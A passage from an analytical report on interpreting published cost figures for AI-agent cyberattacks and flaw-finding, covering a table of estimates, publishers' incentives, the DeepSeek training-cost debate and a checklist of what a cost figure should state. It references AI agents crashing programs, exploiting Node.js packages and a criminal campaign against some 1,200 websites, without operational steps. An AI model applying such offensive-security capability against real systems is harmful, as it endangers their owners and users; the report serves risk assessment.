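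| Lu and colleagues | October 2026 | $0.86 to $9.87 | measured | ten crashes sought with three agents | upper end too high, all leave out labour |
| Fagerland | autumn 2026 | about $50 | estimated | an attack on some 1,200 websites, including failures | unknown |

The prices from Irregular, Xiao and colleagues, and Fagerland are the most useful for judging spread, because they include the cost of failed attempts at tasks an attacker might try. Only Fagerland's comes from a real criminal campaign, though he estimated the bill from outside. His figure supports a judgement about poorly protected websites, but none of the twelve gives the cost of breaking into a single closely guarded network.

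### Who gains from a high or a low price

AI companies can benefit from publishing either low or high cost figures. A low cost per flaw helps a company sell its model to defenders, and a high cost per attack makes the same model seem safer to release. Anthropic at least published the total cost of its OpenBSD search as well as the smaller figure.

Security companies also have reasons to argue both ways. Aldasoro and colleagues found that shares in several of them fell sharply relative to what market movements would predict when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Many observers attributed the fall to investors' fear that the model would make existing security products obsolete. A company in that position benefits from showing that cheap models and good software can do the same work, as AISLE tried to do. But a company that sells protection benefits if attacks look cheap and common, which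 is a reason for caution about Xint's $4.24 figure.

People who think the danger is exaggerated can cite high prices, as Bowley did when he called the model an expensive tester. Government institutes have no products to sell, but their case for funding is stronger when the danger looks greater.

However, a publisher's motives are a poor guide to the size of the error in its figure. The BIS economists had no model to sell, but their estimate was far too high. Checking which attempts and which kinds of token a price covers is usually more informative than asking who benefits from the figure.

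### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

An earlier AI cost figure caused similar confusion. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training the Chinese company's model at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report said this figure left out earlier research and trial experiments. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* checked the main training run and found the number plausible, though perhaps a little high.

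Many readers took DeepSeek's published figure as the cost of developing the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that BofA called the figure "misleading" because it left out research and experiments, though DeepSeek had already said that it did. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that the company spent a total of about $1.6 billion on servers, plus $944 million to operate them. Those totals overstate the cost of any one model, since DeepSeek also used the servers for other work and shared them with an investment firm.

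The figure soon entered the debate over whether the United States should restrict chip exports to China. In testimony to Congress, Allen said that many commentators saw DeepSeek's efficiency as proof that the restrictions had failed and that advanced AI doesn't need huge numbers of American chips. He thought the first claim had some merit but rejected the second. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* contains a rebuttal by the head of Anthropic, a DeepSeek competitor, who supported the restrictions.

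The $5.6 million is a reasonable starting point for estimating the cost of repeating a known recipe, but it is little help in estimating the cost of discovering one. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another openly released model, reports how long training took because a single dollar figure is less representative. With attacks, too, the first group to develop a method pays for all the dead ends, while later groups may pay only for the final run.

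### What a usable price should state

To work out what an attack would cost somebody else, a reader needs at least the following information.

- Tokens by class. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of searching scanned financial records, gives a good example. Claude Opus 5.5 used about 2.31 million tokens of cached input, 150,000 written to the cache, 3,000 of other input and 16,100 of output per attempt. At the stated prices this comes to about $1.55, close to the reported $1.56. Charging every token at the output price would give about $50. *BIABench* (2026) warns that token counts from the user's own software can miss part of a run that is split into several sessions, so it takes some costs from the provider's bill.

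- The price of each class, and the date. Gemini 4 Argon cost an average of $2.45 per attempt in *TreasuryQA Bench*. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Google plans to double all of the model's token prices on 1 December 2026, which would raise the cost of an identical attempt to $4.90.

- Every attempt, and the limit on each. *Frontier3DBench* (2026), a test of creating 3D scenes, prices only the final successful attempt at each task. *DISCERN* (2026), a test of scientific work, leaves out attempts that later ones replaced, and says that its totals are therefore not the full cost. Both are open about this, but an attacker would have to pay for the missing attempts too.

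- The number of successes, and what counts as one. OpenCode caused a crash in all ten of the programs that Lu and colleagues used, but only eight of the crashes passed their test for the known flaw, and none was a break-in. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) gives three prices for one experiment: $0.089 per software package examined, $0.084 for each one successfully exploited, and $0.050 per working exploit, because one package could yield several.

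- The conditions at the target. These include what access the agent starts with, whether anyone is defending the system, and whether a way in is certain to exist. CAISI notes that AISI's simulated network contains a deliberate attack path, which a real network may not. With public tests, the model may also have seen the answers in training. Given only the questions from Kassianik and colleagues' investigation test, without any of the evidence, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points.

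- Human work. This means the hours people spent choosing targets, building tools, guiding the agent and checking its results, along with the skill they needed. For the hacker whose instructions were under 100 Chinese characters long, the token bill may have been most of the cost. If an expert had to spend a week preparing the agent, it would be only a small part.
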